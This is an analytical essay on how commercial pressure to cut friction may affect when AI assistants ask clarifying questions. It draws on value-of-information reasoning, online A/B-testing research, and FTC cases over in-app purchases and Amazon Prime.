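# Commercial Pressure to Reduce Friction and the Elicitation of What Users Want from AI Assistants

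## What does it mean to elicit intent, and when is a question worth its cost?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini take requests in ordinary language, and people seldom include everything that matters. Elicitation means finding out the rest by asking the user, offering choices, or showing a plan or draft for the user to correct. This takes some of the user's time, and the companies that sell assistants have reasons to want less elicitation, because friction (any time, effort or interruption that a product puts between a request and its result) may drive customers away. This pressure may make assistants worse at learning what their users want.

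Suppose a finance manager types only "Make slides for Thursday's board meeting." The message leaves out the audience, the length and the purpose. It could mean a ten-slide review of the quarter or a three-slide case for a hiring freeze, and a manager who wanted one would have little use for the other. The request is underspecified because, given the context the assistant has, it fits several outcomes that the user would not value equally.

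The assistant now has four options. It can ask a clarifying question, which is a question about what the user wants, asked before or during the work, such as "Is this an update, or do you need a decision from the board?" It can look the answer up, if it can open the manager's calendar or last quarter's slides. It can guess without saying so. Or it can make a stated assumption, which means guessing, making the slides and reporting the guess ("I assumed a 20-minute review of the third quarter"). It usually makes sense to look things up first because that takes almost no effort from the user, but the assistant will only find what somebody wrote down.

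*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity, a property of the words, from underspecification, which depends on both the words and the available information. If the calendar entry reads "Board: Q3 results, 20 min", the manager's message is still just as vague, but an assistant that can read the entry has much less to guess.

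### What people leave out

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied deep research agents, which are AI systems that use tools to search the web and write long reports with citations. Three junior researchers used one for two weeks. Wen and colleagues compared the first and last queries in conversations where a researcher rewrote the query after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 pairs, the last query included information missing from the first. The missing information was most often scope, such as a period or a population (45% of the 176), followed by the precise technical term (37%) and preferences about the answer (33%). This suggests that people often discover what they left out by looking at a wrong answer. It doesn't show how often requests in general omit information, because the study selected only conversations in which a researcher had found a reason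 to rewrite.

The right response to a gap in a request depends on why the gap exists. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviewed interactive AI systems from 198 papers and sorted the gaps by what each design assumes about the user's state of mind. If the manager doesn't care which typeface the slides use, the paper calls that detail underconstrained, and any sensible default will do. If the manager knows the slot is 20 minutes long but didn't type it, the detail is underexpressed, and a short question recovers it in seconds. If the manager hasn't yet decided whether to raise the hiring freeze, the preference is indeterminate, and asking "Do you want to propose a hiring freeze?" may produce a shrug or a hasty yes. Two sample opening slides, one with the proposal and one without, would probably help more, because the manager forms the preference while looking at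 them.

Leaving the typeface unspecified does not make the request underspecified by this definition, because the manager values all the outcomes equally. An assistant that asks about it has misjudged what the manager cares about.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, use "underspecified" in a different sense, to describe a problem that lacks the facts needed to reach a unique answer. For example, a patient who asks what to do about pelvic pain has a clear enough goal, but the model lacks the patient's symptoms, risk factors and test results. Huang and colleagues count the missing variables exactly, which makes the test clean, but a model could be good at collecting facts about a case and still be poor at finding out what a user wants.

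An assistant can also guess and tell the user what it assumed, so that the user doesn't have to wait and can still object. Wen and colleagues removed details from benchmark queries and found that, in three of four conditions, agents that stated an assumption lost more answer quality than agents that showed no sign of noticing the gap. The comparison is probably unfair to stated assumptions, because the agents may have noticed mainly the wide gaps, as Wen and colleagues suggest, and because the scores covered only the first answer, before any user could read the assumption and correct it. Still, stating an assumption doesn't make the guess any better, and it helps only if somebody reads it in time.

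### Questions about the goal and requests for permission

Many assistants also interrupt users with permission prompts, which are requests to approve a specific action the assistant has already chosen, such as running a command or sending a message. A clarifying question is about the user's goal, and the assistant asks it while still uncertain what that goal is.

A confirmation prompt can sometimes reveal that an assistant has misunderstood the user. In one example from She and colleagues, a user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel, and the agent proposes to send him money instead. A prompt reading "Send $30 to Daniel?" would expose the mistake. In another, the user tells the agent to "handle" some payment requests, and the agent decides that this means paying overdue tickets. A prompt would expose that guess too, because it is visible in the proposed action. But in the board slides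 example, the manager who wanted a quarterly review and the manager who wanted a hiring freeze would both say yes to "Allow the assistant to create board_deck.pptx?", and the assistant would not learn what either wanted. An assistant can therefore interrupt constantly and elicit very little, so the number of interruptions is a bad measure of how hard it tries to learn what people want.

Both kinds of interruption look alike, though, to a company that measures friction. Online sellers watch the conversion rate, the share of visitors who complete a step the seller wants, such as a purchase or a sign-up. Every extra screen gives visitors another chance to leave.

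### The rule for asking

A question is worth asking when the trouble it can be expected to prevent is greater than the trouble it causes:

**(chance the guess is wrong) × (chance the answer corrects it) × (cost of the error) > cost of asking**

As an invented example, suppose the assistant has a 30% chance of guessing the purpose of the slides wrongly, and asking about it has a 90% chance of correcting a wrong guess. A wrong deck leads to 40 minutes of rework for the manager (rework is the time and money spent correcting or redoing a result that was not what the user wanted). Asking then saves 0.3 × 0.9 × 40 = 10.8 minutes on average. If reading and answering the question takes 2 minutes, the assistant should ask. If a wrong deck instead takes up only 5 minutes, because the manager spots the problem at once and the assistant redoes the slides, asking saves 0.3 × 0.9 × 5 = 1.35 minutes. That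 is less than the 2 minutes the question takes, so the assistant should guess.

With 40 minutes at stake, a question is worth asking once the chance of a wrong guess passes about 6%, but with 5 minutes at stake, the chance has to pass 44%. An assistant that asks whenever it is less than, say, 80% sure will sometimes guess when it should ask in the first case (under-asking) and ask when it should guess in the second (over-asking), even if the threshold works well on average. Both are misjudgements about a particular request, so simply counting questions won't reveal them.

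The rule is a simplified form of what decision theorists call the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a recent statement of it for AI agents. The agent holds beliefs b about the user's possible intentions θ, and U(θ, a) is the worth of action a if the intention is θ. Acting now is worth the best expected result the agent can get on its present beliefs:

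V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

A question leads to some answer y, which moves the beliefs to b_y, after which the agent again picks its best action. The value of the question is the average worth of acting after the answer, minus the worth of acting now:

value of question = Σ P(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

In the slides example, a right deck scores 0 and a wrong one scores −L, where L is the loss from the error. If the agent's guess has a chance p of being wrong, acting now has an expected value of −pL. If the user's answer would correct a share r of the wrong guesses, acting after it has an expected value of −p(1 − r)L, before subtracting the cost of the question. The answer therefore adds prL, and the agent asks if this exceeds the question's cost to the user.

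That derivation includes an assumption that the short version leaves out, which is that an answer never turns a right guess into a wrong one. It also covers only one question ahead, so it undervalues a question like "Who is presenting?", whose answer may matter mostly because it affects what the assistant can sensibly ask next. The share r is low both when the question is badly aimed and when the user has not made up their mind, so a low r does not identify the cause.

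The value of a question depends on how much its answer improves the result, and an answer can clear up a lot of uncertainty without improving anything. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who requests a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. The question about the wood is probably the better one if the picture is for a furniture catalogue, though it would normally not be worth asking.

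Putting numbers into the rule is harder than stating it. The time a question takes includes the wait for an answer, so a question that takes 2 minutes to answer delays the work by a whole night if the assistant asks it after the manager has gone home. The harm from an error depends on who fixes it. As assistants get faster at redoing work, the 5-minute case becomes more common and there is less reason to ask. But this holds only for errors that the user notices in time. If the manager skims the slides, sees nothing odd and finds out in front of the board that the slides answer the wrong question, redrafting them quickly doesn't help.

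### Actions that cannot be undone, and long tasks

When the user can easily correct a result, acting is also a way to elicit intent. A rough draft gives the manager something to object to, and the objection may be more informative than the answer to any question asked in advance. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) include this in the calculation by adding the value of any correction the user might give to the value of acting. They tested it on ambiguous questions with a simulated user, a model that answers the assistant's questions in the user's place. When the simulated user could correct a wrong answer afterwards, an assistant following the calculation asked fewer questions, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell.

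The result reverses when a mistake can't be corrected. Suppose the assistant will email the slides straight to the board. It is now 95% sure of their purpose, but the manager estimates that sending the wrong deck would take five hours of apology and repair. Asking a question is expected to save 0.05 × 0.9 × 300 = 13.5 minutes, more than in the first example, even though the guess is six times less likely to be wrong. High confidence is therefore a poor reason to skip a question before an action that can't be undone.

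Task length also affects whether a question is worth asking, because in a long task more work can come to depend on a guess. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that spends 30 actions building a table for a quarterly report before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. To measure the effect of delay, they gave agents tasks with one piece of information missing, stopped them from asking for it, and supplied it at a fixed point in the run. The figures below are from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark that tests the use of software tools, which showed the clearest pattern. Each figure is the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds.

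| When the missing information arrives | The goal was missing | The input data was missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the run | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

An agent that learns the goal 10% of the way through a run does nearly as well as if it had known from the start, but learning it at 70% is practically no help. The paper's abstract overstates the decline by describing the benefit as almost entirely lost after 10%, when about a quarter of it remains at 30%. Information about which data to use loses its value more slowly, perhaps because agents can find some of it themselves. On a separate set of coding tasks, supplying a missing rule or limit still helped at 90% of the run (0.68, against 0.56 with no help). The samples are small,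 the MCP-Atlas tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, and the models date from late 2025; a stronger model might recover better from a late correction. Still, it makes sense that the goal is the most urgent thing to learn, because almost every step depends on it. An assistant that can ask only one question during a long task should probably ask about the goal, and ask early.

A long task also contains more guesses. Suppose it contains ten, each with a 10% chance of being wrong and 15 minutes to fix. If the rule is applied to each guess separately, none justifies a 2-minute question, because asking would save only 0.1 × 0.9 × 15 = 1.35 minutes on average. But asking about all ten would save 13.5 minutes on average, and if the guesses are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one is wrong. The manager can read and correct a plan listing all ten in four minutes, so the plan is worth showing.

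### Where the rule comes from

The idea is much older than AI assistants. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the value of information in a 1961 book on statistical decisions, and Ronald Howard developed it in a 1966 paper. In its best-known application to helpful software, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Microsoft researcher Horvitz (1999) asked when a program should act on its own, consult the user or stay out of the way.

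His test case was LookOut, a program that worked with the Outlook email and calendar software. Whenever the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability p that the user would want to schedule something. It then compared the expected utilities of acting, asking and doing nothing. The expected utility of acting is p × u(A, G) + (1 − p) × u(A, ¬G), where u(A, G) is the utility of acting when the user has the goal and u(A, ¬G) is the utility when the user does not. The formulas for asking and doing nothing have the same form. Each is a straight line when plotted against p, and the points where the lines cross give two thresholds. The program does nothing when p is below the lower threshold, asks when p is between the two, and acts when p is above the upper one.

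To illustrate with invented utilities on Horvitz's zero-to-one scale, suppose acting is worth 1 if the user wants help and 0 if not, and doing nothing is worth the reverse. Suppose asking is worth 0.8 if the user wants help and 0.6 if not, since a needless question is a nuisance. Then the program should ask whenever p, the probability that the user wants help, is between 33% and 75%. If the user is deep in other work, both values for asking might be 0.2 lower. The two thresholds then meet at 50%, and the range for asking disappears. A modest change in the estimate of how much a question annoys people can therefore leave the program with no reason ever to ask, even though its uncertainty hasn't changed.

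It therefore matters a lot who sets that estimate. LookOut shipped with default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. With a modern assistant, the company mostly sets the estimate, seldom as an explicit number, and may count gains and losses that the user would not.

LookOut asked only whether the user wanted help with scheduling, a narrower question than the ones at issue with the board slides. It did not ask which of several possible appointments the user had in mind. Horvitz's twelve principles include other ways to handle that uncertainty, by making poor guesses easy to reject and matching the precision of the help to how certain the program's inference is. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and let the user take over.

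Choosing between possible questions came later. Decision theorists use the expected value of perfect information for the gain from removing an uncertainty completely. In the first slides example it is 0.3 × 40 = 12 minutes, so no question about the purpose of that deck can save more than 12 minutes on average. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) used this idea to rank clarifying questions on technical help forums. In its example, somebody asks for help with a setting on a computer running the Ubuntu operating system. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good reply. The make of the wifi card is unlikely to matter, and asking whether the user has one exact version on one exact type of processor would probably get a "no" that gives the helper almost no information. The paper's model scores each candidate question by multiplying the probability of each possible answer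 by the usefulness of the post with that answer added, then summing the results.

Rao and Daumé collected about 77,000 posts, each with a question and an answer. They trained the model on about 62,000 of them and had experts judge 500 of those held back for testing. In 27.7% of cases, the model's first choice was a question that an expert had marked as best, compared with 25.2% for a similar neural network without the expected-value structure and 17.5% for chance. This small gain lost statistical significance when the question from the original forum thread was removed from the candidates. The experts hardly agreed on the best question, though one expert's favourite was usually at least acceptable to the other. There seem to be several decent questions for most posts, and avoiding useless ones may matter more than finding the best. The model has no term for the burden of asking, so it only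 ranks questions for someone who has already decided to ask one.

### How preference training works

Modern assistants mostly do not compute any of this explicitly. Whether they ask depends largely on habits from training, especially from a stage called preference training. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer collects pairs of responses to the same request, and people or other models mark the one they prefer. The developer then fits a reward model, a second model that gives each response a score r, to predict these choices. In the usual form, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). The developer then adjusts the assistant so that its responses earn higher scores. This procedure does not penalise questions as such, but a rater who compares a finished set of slides with a question about the audience may well prefer the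 slides, because the benefit of the question would come a turn later, outside the comparison. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, argue that models learn mainly to answer, with little guidance on when to ask, and that judges tend to reward surface quality over useful information. They trained a small model to ask questions that a judge model rated highly, and an agent with its help completed 13.2% of tasks, fewer than the 15.4% it completed with no questions. When they instead rewarded questions for how much the answers revealed about the user's goal, the agent completed 17.8%.

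### Four links in the charge against companies

The claim that commercial pressure erodes elicitation joins four separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. **Companies gain from fewer questions.** Quicker results might bring more sign-ups and more paid use. They might also lose customers who get tired of redoing the work, in which case the company's interest and the user's would largely agree.
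2. **The gain shapes the assistant.** A motive changes nothing until somebody acts on it, whether in training, in the design of the product or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company or developer gives a model before the user's first message.
3. **The assistant then under-asks.** Showing that an assistant asks rarely is not enough, because for many requests the right number of questions is zero. Nor does under-asking prove a commercial cause: a model that never learned to notice gaps would under-ask even if its maker had no interest in speed.
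4. **Users end up with worse results.** The comparison has to count the time that users save by not answering questions as well as the rework they do after a wrong guess, and it has to include the wrong guesses that they never notice.

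## What has research on online conversion found about removing questions and steps?

The belief that questions drive customers away comes largely from online retail, where companies have spent years measuring how sales change when they remove a form field or a checkout page. It is the usual basis for the first of the four claims, that companies gain from asking fewer questions. The evidence is more mixed than the standard advice to cut everything possible suggests.

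### How companies test a change

The main tool in this research is the online controlled experiment, or A/B test. A company randomly splits its visitors into two groups, shows one the existing page and the other a changed version, and compares what they do. Each visitor sees the same version on later visits. Because the split is random, a difference too big to be luck should come from the change.

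In a hypothetical test, 50,000 visitors see a checkout with a phone-number field, and 5.0% of them buy something. Another 50,000 see a checkout without the field, and 5.3% buy something. The difference of 0.3 percentage points has a standard error (the typical size of an error due to chance) of about 0.14 points. The difference is a little over two standard errors from zero, so it passes the conventional 95% test, but the true gain could be anything from 0.03 to 0.57 points. With only 10,000 visitors in each group, the same difference could easily be due to chance.

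The company also has to choose a measure of what counts as better, which it uses to decide whether a change goes live. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, call this measure the overall evaluation criterion. In one of their examples, Microsoft tried six designs for a "Find a home" box on its property site, which earned a fee when visitors clicked through to a partner. The criterion was revenue per user, and the best design raised it by almost 10%.

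Conversion rate suits this method well, which is probably why it became the usual measure. A visitor either buys or doesn't, the website records the result within minutes, and a purchase is close to what the company ultimately wants. The company would have to wait months to learn whether the customer was still glad of the purchase.

Companies have also learned from testing not to trust their instincts. Kohavi and colleagues report that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the measure they targeted. They also cite a count of about 12,000 experiments at Google in 2009, of which only about 10% led to business changes. So there is some reason to doubt a general rule like "fewer fields sell more" until someone has tested it on the page in question.

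### What happens when companies remove steps

The two most famous examples supporting the rule are anecdotes. In 2010 an executive at the travel site Expedia said the company had gained about $12 million a year in profit by deleting an optional "Company" field from its payment form. In 2009 the usability consultant Jared Spool wrote about a large retailer that made customers register before paying. The retailer replaced the "Register" button with a "Continue" button and a note that no account was necessary, and Spool put the gain at $300 million in the first year. Neither story included a sample size, control group or margin of error, and people have presumably retold them because the sums are so large.

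Even if these accounts are accurate, they don't show that each question reduces sales. Expedia's "Company" field was confusing, and some customers thought it meant their bank, entered the bank's address as their own, and then failed the card check. Spool's retailer required an account, and many returning customers couldn't remember their passwords. In both cases the customer gained nothing from answering.

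Broader evidence also favors speed. Kohavi and colleagues cite research at Amazon, Google and Microsoft in which delays of a few hundred milliseconds seriously harmed revenue and user experience, though they mention it only in passing and give no effect sizes. They also describe a test that seemed to contradict this research. Microsoft added code that ran whenever a user clicked on a search result, which slowed the click slightly, and the number of recorded clicks went up. The message that reports a click can be lost when a browser leaves the page quickly, and the delay gave more of these messages time to get through. The increase was therefore not evidence that users preferred the delay.

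### When people prefer the slower service

Some people like waiting, at least if they can see what they are waiting for. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) ran five experiments using imitation travel and dating websites. In the first, 266 people searched for the same flight and got the same list of results, either instantly or after a wait of 10 to 60 seconds. Some of those who waited saw only a progress bar. Others also saw which airline sites the service was searching and watched the fares come in. People who could see the work rated the service's value at 5.36 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the bar. Ratings fell as the wait got longer in both groups.

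In the second experiment, 118 people each used two competing travel sites, one instant and one slow, that returned identical flights, and then chose between them. When the slow site showed the work it was doing, 62% preferred it with a 30-second wait and 63% with a 60-second wait. With only a progress bar, the shares were 42% and 23%. This is solid evidence that people respond differently to the two kinds of waiting, but weaker evidence that most people prefer a wait with the work shown to instant results. If Buell and Norton divided participants evenly, about 59 people saw the work, and with a group that size, 62 or 63% falls just short of ruling out an even split.

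Buell and Norton think this happens because people who see a service making an effort feel that they owe it something. In their third experiment, telling people in advance which sites the service would search helped less than showing the search as it happened (4.49 against 5.13, after a 30-second wait). In the fourth, searching 36 sites instead of 3 made no significant difference to ratings. This is slightly worrying, because it means people rewarded the display of effort more than the amount.

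The effect has a limit, because showing the work can lower ratings when the result is poor. The fifth experiment found this with 280 people and an invented dating site. Participants ticked the traits they cared about, and the site then appeared to check 127 candidates against those traits before presenting a "perfect match". When the photograph was attractive, participants rated a visible 15-second search 4.06 and an instant match 3.34, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. When the photograph was unattractive, they rated the visible search 2.47 and the instant match 3.24.

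All five experiments used simulated services, and nobody spent their own money. Buell, Kim and Tsay's *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency*, which combined field and laboratory experiments in food service, provides some support from real transactions. When customers and staff could see each other, reported quality rose by 17.3% and service times fell by 13.2%. This case differs from the travel site because customers got faster service as well as more visible service.

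None of these experiments added questions, so they bear only indirectly on elicitation. They do show that people judge a delay partly by what they think it is for. *IKEA Effect* similarly finds that people value a thing more when they have worked on it themselves, as long as the work succeeds. A questionnaire that visibly improves the result might therefore raise a customer's opinion of a service, while one that has no visible benefit would probably lower it.

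### How a worse product can win the test

Kohavi and colleagues report that a bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because these now looked good next to the results. Microsoft's executives had made Bing's share of all searches and its revenue per search two of its top long-term goals, so judging the bug by short-term versions of those goals would have favored keeping it.

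Kohavi and colleagues explain the problem by splitting the monthly number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a stretch of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a typical user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, for a total of 20. If bad results push the queries per session up to 2.3, the total rises to 23. If the user then gets fed up and comes back only 8 times a month, the total drops to 18.4, but this may happen long after the experiment has ended. The experimenter can't detect the damage from the number of users either, because the experimenter sets that number by splitting visitors between the versions.

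They solved this by making sessions per user a key part of Bing's criterion, on the theory that satisfied people come back. Queries per session should go down, as long as users still finish their tasks. That condition is hard to check from query counts, because a user who finds the answer at once and a user who gives up both send few queries.

Greg Linden (2012), a former Amazon engineer, described the same failure at Amazon. He recalled on his blog that pop-up advertisements won A/B tests and stayed up for months, until the company could show that they were hurting customers' happiness and its own long-term revenue. Like the Bing account, this is an anecdote.

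A short-term gain can be real. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook on A/B tests, describes a small change to the titles of Bing's advertisements that raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone. The team repeated the experiment several times and found no significant harm to the main measures of user experience. The buggy experiment had raised revenue even more, so the team could not judge from the size of the gain whether users were better off and had to measure other things.

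### Purchases that nobody meant to make

A conversion rate also counts purchases that the customer didn't intend. Between 2014 and 2016 this became a legal problem for Apple, Google and Amazon, whose app stores offered children's games that were often free to download but sold virtual goods for real money. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused all three of billing parents for purchases they had not authorised.

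Apple's store had a password prompt, but according to the FTC's complaint, Apple did not tell parents that entering the password approved a purchase and let a child make unlimited further purchases for 15 minutes. Single charges ranged from 99 cents to $99.99, and one mother reported that her daughter had spent $2,600 in the game "Tap Pet Hotel". Apple received at least tens of thousands of complaints. It settled in January 2014, agreeing to refund at least $32.5 million and to obtain informed consent before charging.

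Google had removed even more steps. According to the FTC's (2014) summary of its complaint, Google required no password when it introduced in-app purchases in 2011, so a child could spend money by tapping a box during a game. Starting in mid- to late 2012, it asked for a password, but the prompt gave no information about the charge, and entering the password opened an undisclosed 30-minute window in which further purchases did not require one. The complaint also alleged that some Google employees called the resulting refund requests "friendly fraud". Google agreed to refund at least $19 million.

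Amazon fought the case and lost. According to Kelley Drye's *Federal Court Finds Amazon Liable for Kids' In-App Purchases*, Amazon started asking for passwords more often after the FTC began investigating, but in early 2013 it still did so only in certain cases, such as a purchase over $20 or a second purchase within five minutes. Once entered, a password often covered purchases for the next hour. An FTC analyst estimated that 42% of in-app purchases were unauthorised. The judge, John Coughenour, thought this might be inflated, and Amazon called the analysis "fundamentally flawed", as Carrier Management (2016) reported. The judge also quoted the head of Amazon's app store describing the complaints as "near house on fire".

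Amazon argued in its defence that customers prefer a seamless experience. In April 2016 Judge Coughenour answered, in a passage the FTC later quoted, that a seamless experience is compatible with asking for consent. He thought one clear notice and request at the start might even be *more* seamless than Amazon's unpredictable password prompts. He also counted the time parents spent seeking refunds as a further injury, and added that many customers had probably never noticed the charges. He refused the FTC's request for a $26.5 million lump sum and ordered a year-long refund process instead, according to Fortune's *Judge Reaches Verdict on Amazon Purchases Made By Kids Without Parents' Permission* (2016). The FTC (2017) reported that more than $70 million in charges were potentially eligible when refunds opened.

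Joshua Wright, the only FTC commissioner who voted against the Apple settlement, made the best argument for the companies. He pointed out that the great majority of customers used the same purchase system and got what they wanted. In his speech *The Economics of Digital Consumer Protection* (2014), he said that a product can harm a tiny share of its users and still leave users better off overall, and that the FTC had not weighed that harm against the benefits.

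This is the same trade-off as in the rule for asking. If an extra prompt takes five seconds and a customer's time is worth $20 an hour, the prompt costs about 3 cents per purchase. Suppose it would stop every unauthorised purchase, and that these average $10. If one purchase in 200 is unauthorised, the prompt saves 5 cents per purchase and is worth having. If it is one in 1,000, the prompt saves only 1 cent, and Wright would be right to leave it out. (These figures are invented. The FTC's estimate of 42% for Amazon, even if badly inflated, would settle the matter.)

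The majority had a good reply in Apple's case, though. Ramirez and Brill (2014), in *Statement of Chairwoman Edith Ramirez and Commissioner Julie Brill*, said they did not object to the 15-minute window. Apple could keep it and add a few words to a prompt that parents already saw, and customers who liked fast purchases would lose almost nothing. Ramirez and Brill also doubted that the market would fix the problem, because parents who don't know about the window can't hold it against Apple, and switching to another phone is slow and expensive.

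The password prompt interrupted the parent and looked like a request for consent, but it didn't show what they were agreeing to. Removing the prompt would have made purchases quicker, and in its existing form it did little to protect anybody.

### Easy to join and hard to leave

The FTC's case over Amazon Prime, the company's paid membership scheme, suggests that companies remove friction selectively. The U.S. District Court's *Order Denying Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2024) describes allegations that Amazon signed people up without clearly disclosing the terms or getting their informed consent, and then gave them no simple way to cancel. Amazon called the cancellation process "Iliad" internally, after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War, according to the complaint quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Violated Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, Judge Rules*.

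Before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting billing details before it disclosed the membership's terms. The rest of the case went to a jury in September 2025. Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) recounts that the parties settled on the fourth day, so no jury decided whether Amazon had made cancelling too hard. Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, of which $1 billion was a civil penalty and $1.5 billion was for customers. It did not admit guilt, and it told Axios that it works hard to make both joining and cancelling simple (*Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit*, 2025). The FTC quoted internal documents in which one employee called driving subscriptions "a bit of a shady world" and another called unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer".

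Under the settlement, Amazon has to offer a clear button for declining Prime and let members cancel by the same method they used to join. It can no longer label the refusal "No, I don't want Free Shipping", according to TheWrap's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Allegations*. The designs the FTC objected to, at both sign-up and cancellation, kept more people paying. A company that optimises for conversion will remove steps that come before the outcome it counts, and may well add steps before cancellation.

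### What carries over to AI assistants

Removing the phone-number field from a checkout form saves the shopper time without changing which shoes they get, because the basket already records what they want and the field mostly helps the seller. But if an assistant doesn't ask a manager whether their board slides should propose a hiring freeze, it may make different slides than it would have made after asking, because the question helps it work out what to make. So we couldn't predict the effect of removing clarifying questions even from a perfect experiment on form fields.

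The better comparison in a shop is the menu where the customer picks a shoe size. It adds a question and a step, but no sensible shop would remove it and send everyone the most common size. Sales might hold up at first, but many customers would return shoes that didn't fit. Sorting questions by whom they serve is more useful than counting them. When an assistant asks "Would you like to connect your email account?", the question may serve mainly the company, while "Do you need a decision from the board?" serves the manager.

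The lesson about measurement applies to AI assistants more directly than the results do. If a company compares an assistant that never asks questions with one that sometimes does, and counts how many users get a finished result within five minutes, the one that never asks will probably win. That measure includes the delay from each question but not the rework after a wrong guess. If the company counts messages per user instead, wrong guesses could look like an improvement because people would write back to correct them, much as Bing's users searched again. Bing's remedy, checking whether people come back, would be fairer. It would still miss the manager who never finds out that a better set of slides was possible, and it would be slow to reveal problems for people whose employer chose the assistant.

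The in-app purchase cases are the closest parallel to agents that can spend money or send messages. A permission prompt from such an agent protects the user only if it makes clear what the user is approving. Coughenour's suggestion of one clear request at the start also fits these agents, and it matches Gulati and colleagues' finding that information about the goal is most valuable early in a task.

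Buell and Norton's results are harder to apply. An assistant that shows its plan while it works may make a wait more pleasant and let the user catch a wrong assumption. But people in their experiments valued a visible search of 3 sites about as much as one of 36, so a company could earn most of the goodwill by showing activity that doesn't help the user see how the assistant has understood the request.

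## What do AI companies gain from fewer questions, and does it show in their instructions?

An online shop earns money when a visitor buys something, so a step that drives buyers away costs it money. The incentives are less simple for AI companies, which may charge by the month, by the amount of text a model processes or by the number of problems it solves. A model's wrong guess can cost the company money under one of these arrangements and bring in extra revenue under another.

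### How the price changes the value of a question

Developers who build software on a company's model usually pay by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. According to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens that Opus 5 reads and $25 per million that it writes. Suppose making the board slides takes 400,000 tokens of reading (old decks, the calendar, the assistant's own earlier steps) and 40,000 tokens of writing. The job costs $3. If the assistant guesses the purpose of the slides wrong and starts again, the customer pays another $3.

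With the earlier figures, a 30% chance of a wrong guess and a 90% chance that a question corrects it, asking saves the customer 0.3 × 0.9 × $3 = 81 cents on average, and the question costs a few cents. Those 81 cents would have been revenue for the company that runs the model, so pricing by the token gives the company no direct reason to have the model ask. The company does have an indirect reason, since developers watch their bills and can switch to a rival's model fairly easily.

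Many people who use an assistant directly pay a flat monthly fee, or nothing. The company then pays for the second run itself, so saving the 81 cents is a reason to have the assistant ask first. That figure is based on list prices, and the company's own costs are presumably lower. The saving matters mostly for long jobs. If the assistant misjudges the tone of a short email, a new draft costs the company a cent or two, which is too little to influence product design.

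Some vendors of customer-service agents charge by result. Intercom, which sells an agent called Fin to other businesses, introduced a price of $0.99 per "resolution". Its definition covers customers who confirm that the answer helped and customers who read the agent's last answer and leave without asking for more help. Some customers in the second group got what they needed and others gave up, but Intercom charges the same for both.

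The invented figures below show how that can affect the incentive to ask a question. In this example, a customer who leaves when the agent asks a question does not count as a resolution, and a quarter of the customers who get a wrong answer ask to speak to a person.

| Of 100 customers with a vague request | Agent answers at once | Agent asks first |
|---|---|---|
| Leave when the agent asks | 0 | 10 |
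| Get the right answer | 60 | 82 |
| Get a wrong answer and ask for a person | 10 | 2 |
| Get a wrong answer and leave | 30 | 6 |
| Resolutions billed | 90 | 88 |
| Revenue | $89.10 | $87.12 |

Asking first helps 22 more customers and earns the vendor about 2% less. The loss is small, and a business that gets complaints from the other 30 people may cancel the contract. Charging by resolution also serves customers better than charging by conversation, because the vendor earns nothing when somebody asks for a human agent. But the vendor gains little directly from helping the 22 additional customers, so it would need another reason to care about them.

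### What companies sell and what they measure

Companies sell speed openly. Pulse 2.0 reports that Opus 5 has a fast mode that runs about 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. If the slides normally take ten minutes, a customer can pay another $3 to get them in four. A question that takes two minutes to answer would use up a third of the six minutes the customer paid to save.

AI companies also advertise their models' independence. Anthropic's launch post *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the company's own testers found the model handles ambiguity "without hand-holding". That might mean the model guesses well or looks things up, and neither would be a fault. Still, it would be odd for a company to boast in a launch post that its new model asks more questions than the old one, even if the questions were good.

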